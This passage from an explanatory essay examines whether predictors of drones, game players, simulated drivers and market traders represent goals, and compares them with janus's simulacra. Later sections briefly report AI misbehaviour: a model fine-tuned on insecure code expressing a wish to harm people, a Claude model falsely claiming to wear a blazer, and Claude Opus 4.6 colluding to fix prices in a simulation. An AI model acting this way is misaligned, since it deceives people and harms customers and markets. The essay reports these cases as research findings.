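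The best method tested, AeroMIR, is a small vision-language model that receives the radar track, a summary of how the drone moved relative to the site under observation, one camera image and written definitions of the missions. It identified the mission in 71.6 per cent of test flights, compared with 67.9 per cent for the best model that used only radar trajectories. Guessing would score 20 per cent. Both models' scores are averages over three choices of test programs, with a standard deviation of about five points, so AeroMIR's lead is small. Without training on the task, the same underlying model scored 20.2 per cent, even with a correct description of the payload.

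Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy on familiar flight programs, so it is unclear how much accuracy the classifiers lose when the tactics change. A large drop would suggest that they rely on cues specific to particular programs, such as the size of the circle a reconnaissance drone flies. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because if every strike ends in a straight run at the target, a classifier can recognise new strikes from that regularity alone.

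The results for individual missions are more informative. The table shows what percentage of each mission's test flights the two methods recognised and how many flight programs they had for training.

| Mission | Training programs | AeroMIR | Best trajectory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | 4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| Reconnaissance | 4 | 71.9 | 99.3 |
| Probe | 1 | 24.4 | 3.0 |
| Strike | 3 | 94.1 | 88.9 |
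| Escape | 1 | about 73 | about 73 |

(The escape figures follow from the overall accuracy, because every mission had the same number of test flights.)

In a probe, the drone tests a boundary without committing to an attack. This is the mission most like a feint, and both methods usually failed to recognise it. They may have failed because a probe resembles other missions for much of the flight and differs mainly in what the drone will do next. This explanation is more likely than a lack of training data, because the methods had only one training program each for probe and escape but did much better on escape.

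Missing data made recognition harder too. Chen and colleagues measured this with the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AeroMIR's average F1 score over the five missions fell from 69.8 to 59.5 per cent when a stretch of radar data covering 40 per cent of the flight was removed. With only the first quarter of the radar readings, its score was 44.4 per cent, slightly below that of the best trajectory model.

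### When commitment means getting closer

In their November 2026 World of Tanks study, Peché and colleagues are unusually open about where such labels come from. They had data from about 22,500 battles but no record of what the players wanted, so they used a steady approach to a base as a proxy for commitment.

This substitute fails in the cases that best distinguish a goal from a habit. Suppose a player wants to reach a base but finds the street blocked and drives away from the base to get around the obstacle. The distance grows, so the player is no longer labelled as committed, although the goal hasn't changed. Another player drives steadily towards one base to draw defenders there and then turns to a second. This player is labelled as committed to the first base throughout the approach. Peché and colleagues acknowledge that detours and changes of plan make the labels noisy, and they did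 not check the labels against players' real intentions.

Peché and colleagues' model predicts, among other things, which base each vehicle will go to. It found 94.6 per cent of the cases labelled positive, but only 45.9 per cent of its positive predictions were right. They attribute this low precision to the rarity of positive cases. Even a perfect score would show only that the model could predict a steady approach.

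The predictions were still useful. The researchers combined them with hand-written rules to direct computer-controlled vehicles, and teams with these vehicles won 281 of 410 battles against teams whose computer-controlled vehicles went to the closest base. As with the poker and Stratego programs, a system can do well in a contest without accurately measuring anyone's intentions.

### Predicting what the fog hides

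Forecasting hidden opponents bears more directly on what prediction alone produces. In the strategy game StarCraft, each player sees only the area near their own units, and a "fog of war" hides the rest of the map. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a "defogger" trained on 65,000 games between people. It received one player's view and predicted how many enemy units of each type were in each square of a coarse grid, either at that moment or up to 30 seconds later. The training data had no labels for the players' strategies, but it did include the true positions of the hidden units, which game replays contain but a real opponent would not provide.

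The researchers compared the defogger with simple rules like those in existing StarCraft programs. One rule leaves each hidden unit where the player last saw it, until the player looks there again and finds nothing. Another never removes a unit from any place where it has appeared. A third also infers unseen buildings from units that a player can't produce without them. The table gives F1 scores for the best rule in each case and for a version of the defogger with a separate memory for each part of the map.

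| Seconds ahead | Hidden units, best rule | Hidden units, defogger | Enemy buildings, best rule | Enemy buildings, defogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The rules were already good at predicting which buildings an enemy had, so a model of the player could add little. The defogger was much better than the rules at locating hidden units. But it had most of that advantage even at a horizon of zero seconds, when there was no future to predict. The advantage could come from regularities such as where armies usually stand at a given stage of the game.

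Synnaeve and colleagues suggest that long-range planning is possible in such settings because each player pursues one of a limited number of long-term goals. The defogger may represent those goals or a player's general strategy, but the researchers did not look for either in its activations.

The researchers did test whether the model's predictions helped a StarCraft program win. When the program used five-second forecasts to decide what to build, its win rate rose from 61 to 66 per cent, the same as when it received the true number of enemy units. Forecasts did not help it decide where to send its army. The enemy's true positions did not help either, and with them the win rate fell to 57 per cent. The program's tactical rules, which the researchers had not adjusted for the extra information, were therefore at least part of the problem.

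A more recent StarCraft model predicts the player's own side much better than the enemy's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, trained a language model, StarWM, on written descriptions of the game. It receives the player's current view and intended actions, and predicts the player's view five seconds later. They scored how far the predicted layout of units and buildings was from the true one, so lower scores are better. For the player's own side, StarWM scored 3.46, compared with 8.37 for copying the current view. For the visible enemy, it scored 18.09, worse than the 16.13 for copying.

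The difference is unsurprising, because StarWM receives its own side's orders but not the enemy's. It also receives only one moment of the game, whereas the defogger has a memory. Adding two earlier moments improved the enemy predictions slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better predictions would need a stronger memory and a belief state.

Ye, Natarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability*, built a forecaster with something like a belief state. In their simulations, a team of searchers tracks one adversary, which is trying to reach a hideout and changes its route or its destination when they detect it. The forecaster receives the searchers' positions and occasional detections, but no label for the destination. It predicts the adversary's position as a mixture:

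p(position | detections) = Σ πₖ × p(position | component k)

Each component is a bell-shaped probability distribution over the map, and πₖ is its weight. During training, an extra term pushes the components to represent distinct possibilities. On average, the method's log-likelihood (the log loss with its sign reversed) was about 32 per cent higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

This formula resembles the mixture over goals in an ideal predictor, but its components need not represent goals. One component might represent "heading to the eastern hideout", while another might only cover places the adversary could have reached since the last detection. A blocked-route test could distinguish the two. The adversary followed hand-written policies, so the forecaster might also learn those fixed responses without learning why they help the adversary.

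### A feint against a known rule

Other researchers study the problem from the deceiver's side. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) explains that researchers commonly treat deceptive planning as intention recognition in reverse. The observer considers a goal more likely when the actor's path stays closer to the best route to it, so the actor chooses a path that makes this rule give the wrong answer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) likewise assumes a passive observer who expects actors to take the best route.

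Suppose a raider wants to reach one of two depots, north or south, and the defender has a single patrol. When the raider is halfway, the defender sends the patrol to the depot the forecast favours. The predictor's training data contain 1,000 earlier approaches, half to each depot. In 98 per cent of them the raider went straight to its target, and in the rest it headed for the other depot first. Of the 500 raiders heading north at the halfway point, 490 reached the north depot, so the forecast gives a raider heading north at that point a 98 per cent chance of reaching the north depot.

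A raider who wants the southern depot and knows this rule can head north until the patrol leaves, then turn south. The predictor gave this outcome a probability of 2 per cent, so its loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91 nats.

Modelling the raider's type would not help and could make the forecast worse. A raider that has gone straight to its target ten times looks like a "direct" type, so the predictor becomes even more confident that it will go straight again. But the raider went straight only because that worked, and now that the patrol is in the way, it uses the feint to get around it. This is a version of the blocked-route test in which the defender creates the blockage by acting on the forecast.

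A goal-level model needs to represent what the raider wants, what the raider expects the patrol to do, and the cost of each path. Suppose that reaching an unguarded depot is worth 10 points to the raider, reaching a guarded one is worth 2, and the extra distance of a feint costs 3. For a raider who wants the southern depot, the options are worth:

| Raider's path | Patrol follows the forecast | Patrol always stays in the north |
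|---|---|---|
| Straight to the south | 2 | 10 |
| North first, then south | 7 | 7 |

The goal-level model predicts a feint if the patrol follows the forecast and a direct approach if the patrol always stays in the north. A model that has only counted past feints gives a feint a 2 per cent probability in both cases.

But if the defender acts on the better model, the raider's best choice changes again. When the patrol always goes to the depot that the raider seems not to be approaching, the raider can safely head straight for its target. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. With these numbers, at equilibrium the raider feints half the time and the patrol follows the raider's heading 69 per cent of the time. Both of the raider's options are then worth 4.5 points on average.

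At that equilibrium, a predictor can't infer anything about the raider's target from its heading at the halfway point. Even with a perfect model of how raiders reason, it could do no better than assign each depot a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Poor forecasts of a skilled deceiver are therefore weak evidence that a predictor has no model of goals.

The raider can't hide its target indefinitely. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* describes Masters and Sardina's observation that every path has a last deceptive point. Once an actor is close enough to its goal, it gains nothing more from deception and should head straight there. Forecasts should improve after this point, although the defender may have little time left to respond.

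The raider may have turned south because it had planned a feint, changed its mind or made a mistake, and the defender has to assume some degree of competence in the raider to choose between these explanations. The evidential-reasoning system discards its earlier estimate of intent when new evidence conflicts with it too strongly. That is sensible if the opponent has changed its mind, but if the approach to the wrong depot was a feint, it is useful evidence that this opponent deceives.

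### Too few feints to learn from

Training on the raiders' past approaches gives a predictor little reason to develop a goal-level model. Only 20 of the 1,000 approaches were feints. Even if a model could recognise every one of them at the halfway point, the most it could save, on average, is:

−0.98 × ln 0.98 − 0.02 × ln 0.02 = 0.098 nats per approach

Past feints may also be a poor guide to future ones. The raiders in the training data were not trying to defeat this predictor, because it did not yet exist. Once raiders learn its rule, they have a reason to feint more often and in ways that the data do not contain, and more records from the same period would not solve this. Some past feints may also be mislabeled, since the people recording them may have mistaken them for attacks.

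Designers of simulations choose how many feints to include, so a system that predicts feints reliably in simulated data may be less reliable in real use. In Teng and colleagues' data, 18.15 per cent of samples are feints and 18 per cent are attacks. When their system predicted intentions half a second ahead, it identified 85.4 per cent of the feints, and 90.6 per cent of its "feint" predictions were right. These figures imply that it mislabelled about 2 per cent of the other samples as feints. If only 2 per cent of real approaches were feints and the error rates stayed the same, just 47 per cent of its "feint" predictions would be right.

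Simulations in which both sides adapt would provide better training data. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu et al., 2026) studies repeated deception against an observer that learns. Researchers could record such encounters, train a forecaster on the tracks alone and probe it for the deceiver's true destination while the deceiver is still heading elsewhere. They would then need to test the forecaster on encounters with an observer that follows a different rule. If the forecaster had learned only what past feints looked like, it should keep predicting the same feints. If it represented the deceiver's goal and how the deceiver expected the observer to react, it should predict feints suited to the new rule.

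## Running predictors forward as simulated drivers and traders

A forecast can also produce behaviour. Suppose a predictor gives a car a 38 per cent chance of braking in the next second. Instead of waiting to see what a real driver does, a program can choose "brake" at random 38 per cent of the time and move a simulated car accordingly. A closed-loop rollout repeats this many times:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next move or order.
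2. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities.
3. The simulated road or order book changes to reflect the draw.
4. The changed scene becomes part of the model's input, and the model makes its next forecast.

The 38 per cent comes from the earlier junction example. If the first draw is "brake", the probability that the car will turn rises from 0.30 to 0.63, and the probability that it will brake in the next second rises from 0.38 to 0.58. If the first draw is "don't brake", they fall to 0.10 and 0.26. Each draw makes similar draws more likely, so the simulated car gradually settles into turning or going straight, although nobody chose a plan for it. With an ideal predictor, the rollouts have the same statistics as if the program had given 30 per cent of the drivers a plan to turn at the start.

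The counter that made the same forecasts at the junction would also produce the same rollouts. Consistent behaviour in a simulated car is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a plan. (Janus's account of language models as simulators relies on the same loop, with words in place of moves.)

### Traffic as a sequence of tokens

*MotionLM*, a Waymo model, divides each path into half-second steps and describes each step by the change in position along two axes. Each axis has 13 possible values, giving 169 (13 × 13) motion tokens. A value of zero means "the same change as last time", so a car at a steady speed keeps repeating one token. An eight-second rollout of two road users uses 16 tokens for each, and every token has a learned label identifying its road user.

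At each step the model draws both road users' tokens independently, and each draw can affect the other road user only from the next step onwards. This is a reasonable simplification, because drivers generally need at least half a second to release the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. In a version without this exchange between tracks, the predicted paths overlapped at a rate of 4.0 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the full model.

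The researchers could also fix one road user's path and simulate the other's. In one scene, the most likely forecast for a pedestrian considered alone was that they would cross the road. When the researchers fixed the path of a turning car, the simulated pedestrian waited.

Such a reaction makes sense only if the model receives the fixed path one step at a time. Revealing the whole path in advance improved the main accuracy score by 8.2 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent when it was revealed step by step, but it made the reactions misleading. Suppose a driverless car is waiting behind another car. In recorded traffic the two usually move off together, so a model that receives the driverless car's future path will predict that the car in front moves too. A planner relying on this forecast could drive into that car.

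### Scoring a simulated street

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main public test of simulated traffic. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement, and must generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users, updating every position ten times a second. They must model the car that recorded the scene separately from the other road users. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains that this is so engineers could in principle replace that car's model with new driving software.

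Only one real future exists for each scene, so the score measures how probable that future is under the simulated ones. For a feature such as speed, the program sorts the simulated values into a histogram and finds the probability of the bin that contains the real value. It then averages over time:

feature score = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p(real value at time t)]

If a tenth of the simulated speeds always fall in the right bin, the score for speed is 0.1. Collisions have only two bins, so if the real car did not crash and the simulated one crashes in 4 of the 32 versions, the score is about 28/32, or 0.875. The overall realism score is a weighted sum, and *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights for the 2025 version.

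| Group | Features and weights |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration (0.05 each) |
| Interaction | Collisions (0.25), distance to the nearest road user (0.10), time to collision (0.10) |
| Road | Leaving the road (0.25), distance to the road edge (0.05), running red lights (0.05) |

A perfect copy of the real future scores below 1 because the histogram pools values from different moments. In the 2023 version, this copy scored 0.722, the best entry scored 0.645 and a constant-velocity model scored 0.287.

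The next table gives results on the 2025 version. The constant-velocity figures come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), and the rest come from Pei and colleagues. SMART is a small transformer that predicts motion tokens, and the last two rows show versions of it with further training.

| Model | Motion | Interaction | Road | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
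| SMART | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 | 0.7814 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 | 0.7846 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 | 0.7858 |

Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, May 2026) reported a score of 0.7867 for another version of SMART. Its table gives every model full marks for red lights, which adds about 0.001 to the score, so this version and SMART-R1 are practically level.

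### Why copies of human driving drift

These models learn by imitation. During ordinary training, the model receives the real history at every step, so an error in one forecast doesn't affect the next. In a rollout, each error changes the input for the following step.

Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the model turns it half a degree too far in the same direction at every half-second step. In training, each error would put the car about 6 centimetres to one side before the next step started again from the true position. In a rollout the errors build up, and after eight seconds the car is about 8 metres off course. Recorded drivers rarely stray that far because they steer back much sooner, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover.

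Montali and colleagues' results with Wayformer, a forecaster trained in the ordinary way, fit this explanation. When Wayformer made a new plan twice a second, its realism score was 0.575. Replanning ten times a second should have helped it react, but it also meant feeding its own errors back more often, and the score fell to 0.338, only slightly better than constant velocity.

Replaying the recorded tracks would avoid drift, but replayed cars can't react. If the driverless car under test brakes earlier than the original did, the car behind may drive into it. Montali and colleagues say that replayed traffic therefore makes drivers look much more aggressive than they are.

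In closed-loop training, a model learns from its own outputs. One method, CAT-K (closest among top K), runs the model forward and, at each step, chooses from the K most likely tokens the one that stays closest to the recorded path. Training then makes that token more likely. This gives the model examples of returning to the path after its own small errors.

Pei and colleagues and Ahmadi and colleagues added reinforcement learning, which generates whole futures and uses the realism score itself as the reward. In RLFTSim, each simulated future earns a reward according to how much it helps the group:

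reward for future i = average score with one future left out − score with future i left out

The reward is positive if the group does worse than usual without that future. The table shows only small gains from closed-loop training, perhaps because SMART was already fairly stable. When Ahmadi and colleagues instead rewarded only avoiding collisions and staying on the road, realism on their validation data fell slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786.

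More human data made a larger difference. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) put a car controlled by SMART among replayed traffic. When SMART was trained on 10 minutes of human driving, the car caused a collision in 25 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 3.3 per cent with 30 hours of driving and 1.6 per cent with 52 days. They cite Waymo's 2025 study of scaling laws for motion forecasting and planning to support the claim that robust imitation usually needs large amounts of human driving.

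### A market generated one order at a time

TradeFM, which Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues released in February 2026, has 524 million parameters. They trained it on 10.7 billion tokens covering more than 9,000 American stocks. Each token records whether an event adds or cancels an order, whether the order is to buy or sell, and which of 16 ranges each of its price, size and timing falls into, so there are 16,384 possible tokens. The simulator matches orders as an exchange would, by best price and then by earliest order.

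A rollout can't be expected to reproduce the orders that followed. In *LOBERT*, Linna, Iosifidis and colleagues (2025) trained an order-book model that predicted every part of the next message correctly only 27.8 per cent of the time, even with prices and sizes grouped into coarse ranges. (They designed LOBERT to forecast price movements directly, because generating every intervening message is too slow for traders who need an answer within milliseconds.) Researchers therefore check whether simulated markets match real ones statistically.

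Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues started each rollout from 1,024 real events and generated 1,024 more. The rollouts covered nine stocks and nine months that were not in the training data. For comparison, the researchers ran two simpler models through the same exchange simulator: a zero-intelligence model with realistic order frequencies and a self-exciting (Hawkes) model. The table shows the largest gap between the real and simulated cumulative distributions, so zero is a perfect match.

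| Quantity | Zero intelligence | Hawkes | TradeFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price change over 10 seconds | 0.376 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Price change over 120 seconds | 0.429 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Time between events | 0.651 | 0.515 | 0.281 |
| Spread | 0.400 | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| Volume on the buying side | 0.460 | 0.296 | 0.386 |

TradeFM matched price changes best, and its rollouts also reproduced heavy tails (extreme price changes are more common than in a normal distribution). The exchange rules alone can't explain this, because the zero-intelligence model used the same rules and did much worse. But the Hawkes model, which contains no traders, matched the spread better than TradeFM did. Acero's rollouts had also gone wrong on the spread in the market with traders.

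Microsoft's market simulator, MarS, works on a similar principle. According to Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues, it has about a billion parameters and covers about 500 Chinese stocks. They did not compare the two systems' accuracy, because MarS needs the full order book as input, whereas TradeFM receives only the events.

### What an injected order shows

A simulated market is most useful if its participants react sensibly to something new. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues tested this with one sample stock by injecting artificial orders at ten times the normal frequency. The price, averaged over 10 rollouts, rose when they injected buy orders and fell when they injected sell orders.

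They describe this as realistic, and the price moves in the right direction, but the exchange rules could produce the same result without any reaction from traders. Suppose the best buying price is $10.00 and sellers are offering 100 shares at each of $10.01, $10.02 and $10.03. The midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $10.005. An injected purchase of 200 shares uses up the two cheapest offers, which raises the midpoint to $10.015 before anyone has responded.

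To test the simulated participants, researchers would have to examine the orders that TradeFM generates afterwards. Sellers might replace the missing offers, or other buyers might follow the price up. Researchers could compare these responses, and how long the price change lasted, with those that follow large purchases in real markets. They would also need to follow the rollout for some time, because Mohl and colleagues' steering changed their order-book model's next forecast more reliably than the orders it generated later.

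### Drivers who persist and traders who need not

In a traffic rollout, a simulated driver keeps the same identity from start to finish. Every token belongs to a particular road user. A simulated car's position and speed carry over from one step to the next, and its past moves remain in the model's input. The rules of the Waymo challenge also prevent road users from entering or leaving during the eight-second rollout.

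That identity is only a continuous track and need not include a stable type or goal. Pei and colleagues show two rollouts of the same junction. In one, the cars slow down for a pedestrian and for each other, and in the other they turn and cross quickly. A car that has driven cautiously so far in a rollout will probably continue to, for the same reason the braking car at the junction settles into turning. But the program samples each rollout separately, so the same car can be cautious in one and aggressive in the other.

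TradeFM's market-level rollouts are a single anonymous stream. If the model generates two purchases in a row, no field identifies who made them. An order stays in the simulated book until it trades or is cancelled, but the simulation doesn't need a trader who persists from one order to the next.

Something like a persistent trader could still appear. If the model has learned the effects of order splitting, a run of purchases will lead it to generate more of them. But this can last only while evidence of the run remains in the input, which for TradeFM holds 1,024 events. For a heavily traded stock such as Apple, that covers two to five minutes, far too short for an order split over days. The program also penalizes repetition when it draws tokens, which might break up long runs of similar orders.

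TradeFM was also trained on sequences of orders from single participants. When a flag in the input is set to "participant", a rollout represents the orders of one trader rather than the anonymous stream. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues found, as they expected, that order sizes and timing varied less in these rollouts than in those for the whole market. A more informative test would be whether a simulated participant keeps buying or selling for as long as the order splitters in the Tokyo data did.

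### Realistic driving without a destination

Cars can match human speeds and avoid collisions by following good reactive rules. SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written driving rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of Waymo's test, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The learned models do better, but they could do so by having better rules for following other cars and staying in lane, without representing where drivers are going.

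The score also has flaws that make the last small improvements hard to interpret. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, points out that it doesn't take timing into account, so braking too early can score the same as braking at the right moment. In a sample of the Waymo data, 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road, mostly because of labelling errors. Cornelisse copied the recorded paths but removed every collision and road departure. The corrected paths scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Ahmadi and colleagues also warn that scores may have levelled off partly because of weaknesses in the measure.

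The standard test also doesn't show how simulated drivers respond to an unexpected action. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks generate the driverless car's path together with everyone else's, so they don't test what happens when that car departs from the recording.

Agents with goals can score lower on realism than a model trained to imitate. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated drivers by self-play, with copies of the same agent sharing the road. Each agent received a destination, earned one point for reaching it and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. Without human data, these agents scored 0.680 for realism, compared with 0.755 for SMART, the imitation model. They drove too fast, finishing in 38 steps on average. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training raised their realism to 0.725 and slowed them to 64 steps. It also reduced their rate of at-fault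 collisions with replayed traffic to 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for SMART.

Passing the blocked-route test would be better evidence that a simulated driver has a goal. It would not directly raise the Waymo score, which doesn't measure progress towards a destination. Montali and colleagues explain that goals are hard to extract reliably from recordings.

Ahmadi and colleagues' second experiment comes closer. They gave RLFTSim a destination for each road user and rewarded it for getting the road user there. The share of road users that missed their destinations fell from 16.6 to 9.2 per cent, with almost no loss of realism (0.7830 to 0.7819). The model could make a car turn left or make a U-turn from the same starting scene, depending on the destination. It was also better than the original model at reaching places the real vehicle had not gone. It can therefore adapt a route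 to a goal, but the goal came from the input, as it did with the Manhattan taxis. The tests also changed the destination rather than closing the road.

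## Whether the latent agents resemble simulacra

Janus's 2022 account of simulacra covers whatever appears when someone runs a predictor forward, so it includes simulated drivers and traders. It is less clear whether they have the properties that make people interested in simulacra, such as goals and beliefs, or whether a well-known argument for the safety of language models applies to them.

### A law of motion and what it moves

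Janus compares the trained model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern how a rock, a storm and a person with plans change from one moment to the next. In the Game of Life, the rule for turning cells on and off corresponds to the model, and a glider (a small pattern that travels across the grid) is a simulacrum. A simulacrum can have goals but doesn't need any.

Janus thinks people are mistaken when they treat the knowledge or aims of one character a language model simulates as the model's own. Similarly, when one student passes an exam and another fails, we attribute the results to what each student knows, not to the laws of physics that govern them both. A predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability, because predicting an agent doesn't require sharing its aims.

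janus's definition of a simulator covers any model trained to predict its data without labels, whether the data is language, pixels or game states, so MotionLM and TradeFM both qualify. Their simulacra include simulated traffic jams as well as simulated cars, so the term is not limited to agents.

Janus also gives a stricter version that covers only models trained on single-step predictions with a *proper scoring rule*. Such a rule, for example log loss, gives a model its best expected score when it reports the true probabilities. The stricter version excludes SMART-R1 and RLFTSim because their later training rewarded whole simulated futures.

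This weakens one of janus's arguments for those two models. In ordinary pretraining, a language model gets no feedback on the consequences of its own output, so janus sees no reason for it to develop preferences about them, such as a preference for text that is easy to predict. A traffic model rewarded for its rollouts does get that feedback.

Janus leaves open what happens when the data omit some causes of behaviour or cover only some possible conditions. If the data cover only some conditions, several "laws" may fit them equally well but predict different behaviour in the others. Both problems are serious for traffic records, which omit destinations and contain few unusual road closures.

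### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a narrower claim about AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many *personas*, meaning characters with recognisable traits, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Later training on dialogues refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. The Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished model behaves.

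In one example from Marks and colleagues, a language model completes a short story. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but doesn't know that he has been pursuing the same job for months. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. The researchers argue that to write this, the model has to represent what each character wants and believes.

Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from surprising results of further training. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. According to the persona selection model, this happens because someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the researchers changed the requests to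 ask for insecure code explicitly, the wider change did not appear, because writing the code was then only a sign of following instructions.

Researchers also found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the training seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model could already represent.

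Marks and colleagues expect that assistants might become less like personas if developers trained them on data that people don't normally handle, such as readings from industrial sensors. They are discussing models that have already learned from text. A model trained only on radar tracks has not learned any characters from text.

### Drivers and traders against six criteria

The table compares characters in text with simulated drivers and traders. "Absent" means the model's data or output format rules the property out, and "untested" means none of the experiments covered so far tested for it.

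| | Character in text | Simulated driver | Simulated trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Present, with lapses | Present as a track, untested as a stable type | Absent as an identity in anonymous streams, untested in single-participant streams |
| Goals | Present | Present if supplied as an input, otherwise untested | Untested |
| Beliefs distinct from the model's own | Present | Untested | Untested |
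| Self-description | Present, sometimes false | Absent | Absent |
| Selection by prompt | Present | Present, within the recorded fields | Present, within the recorded fields |
| Action outside the recorded domain | Present | Absent | Absent |

Janus notes that characters in text can disappear when the scene changes, though janus also used GPT-3 to run simulations that stayed continuous for up to hundreds of pages. Even an assistant can be inconsistent within one reply. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it did, answered that it didn't, and then corrected itself. A car in the Waymo challenge is more persistent in one way, because the rules don't let it leave during the rollout. But nobody has measured whether a cautious simulated driver stays cautious for longer than the traffic around it would explain.

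The evidence on drivers' goals is weaker than the table may suggest, because it comes from models that received destinations as inputs. ToMnet did infer agents' preferences in mazes, so a model can learn to do this through training on prediction when the data are suitable.

Linda is an example of a character whose beliefs differ from the model's own. The text states that David wants the job, so the model has that information but Linda doesn't. Researchers could test for something similar in a traffic model with drone recordings of a cyclist hidden behind a parked van. They would need pairs of drivers who approach at the same speed, only one of whom had a view of the cyclist a few seconds earlier. If the model represents what each driver has seen, it should forecast more braking for the driver who had that view. If it has only learned that cars ignore hidden cyclists, the two forecasts should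 be the same. The model would need a longer history than Waymo's one second to cover the earlier view.

Self-description is easier to judge. MotionLM outputs changes in position and TradeFM outputs orders and cancellations, so neither can describe the driver or trader it simulates. Characters in text do describe themselves, but not always correctly. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and tie. Self-description is therefore weak evidence of an accurate self-model.

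A user can also prompt a language model for a character in a few words, such as "a nurse who is late for her shift". Janus attributes this flexibility to language, which can combine familiar words to describe new people and situations. To get the same nurse from MotionLM, the user would have to supply a one-second recording of her driving, which would also fit many other people.

A prompt can still select a type of agent if the record reveals that type. Karvonen's chess model played better or worse depending on the moves so far and on how its activations were steered. Marks and colleagues describe language-model traits, such as sycophancy, that researchers can strengthen in the same two ways, by prompting or by changing activations. The chess player's skill is therefore the closest match to a persona trait that researchers have found in a record of behaviour, though it is only one trait.

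People have connected so many tools to text that a character in text can write a program or run a business. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices. A trading model connected to an exchange could also cause harm, but only through the orders it places.

### A simulated driver with a destination

The drivers in RLFTSim are good evidence that latent agents resemble simulacra. Each has its own track and heads for a destination that a user can choose. A single network produces all of them, so two drivers can have conflicting aims (one may need to cross in front of the other) without the network having either aim. This matches janus's distinction between a simulator and its simulacra.

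The resemblance has limits. A satellite navigation system also accepts a destination and finds another route when a road closes, but nobody would call its route a character. RLFTSim's training also weakens the resemblance, because it rewarded the network when road users reached their destinations. In janus's account, ordinary predictive training doesn't favour any simulacrum's success, since predicting an agent that fails can score just as well. RLFTSim's reward does favour success, so the network is partly an ordinary goal-seeking agent that receives its goal as an instruction.

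The Manhattan taxi model, with its goal compass, doesn't have this problem, because it learned only to predict the next turn. Although the model received the destination as an input, that alone doesn't distinguish the taxi from a character in text, because Linda's story also states what David wants. But David hides his ambition from Linda, so the story makes sense only if the two believe different things, whereas nothing in the taxi's task requires anyone to hold a belief.

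### A market with a share of momentum traders

The case against resemblance is strongest in Acero's simulated market, where the probe recovered the share of momentum traders, which is a property of the whole market. A language model with only this kind of knowledge might represent how angry an online forum was without distinguishing between the people posting.

Running the model forward doesn't turn the share of orders from each type of trader into individual traders. Suppose there are only momentum traders and mean reverters, and two equally likely kinds of market. Momentum traders send 80 per cent of the orders in one and 20 per cent in the other. The price has been rising, so momentum traders buy and mean reverters sell. If the model draws a purchase, the probability that this is the momentum-heavy market rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second purchase raises it to 0.94.

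The same kind of updating made a simulated car at the junction settle into turning or going straight. Here, it makes the whole market settle into following trends, though the two purchases may have different buyers. Janus's definition would still count the market as a simulacrum, although it is more like weather than a person.

This verdict applies to anonymous streams. TradeFM also trained on sequences of orders from single participants, and a model of those might represent something closer to an individual trader. The fruit-fly network, whose data followed each fly individually, separated males from females.

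### Whether imitating people brings their values

The comparison with simulacra affects an argument that some researchers give for feeling reassured about current language models:

1. A model trained to predict people will behave as people do when someone runs it forward.
2. The behaviour it copies includes human values, such as kindness and honesty.
3. Later training can select the behaviour that shows those values.

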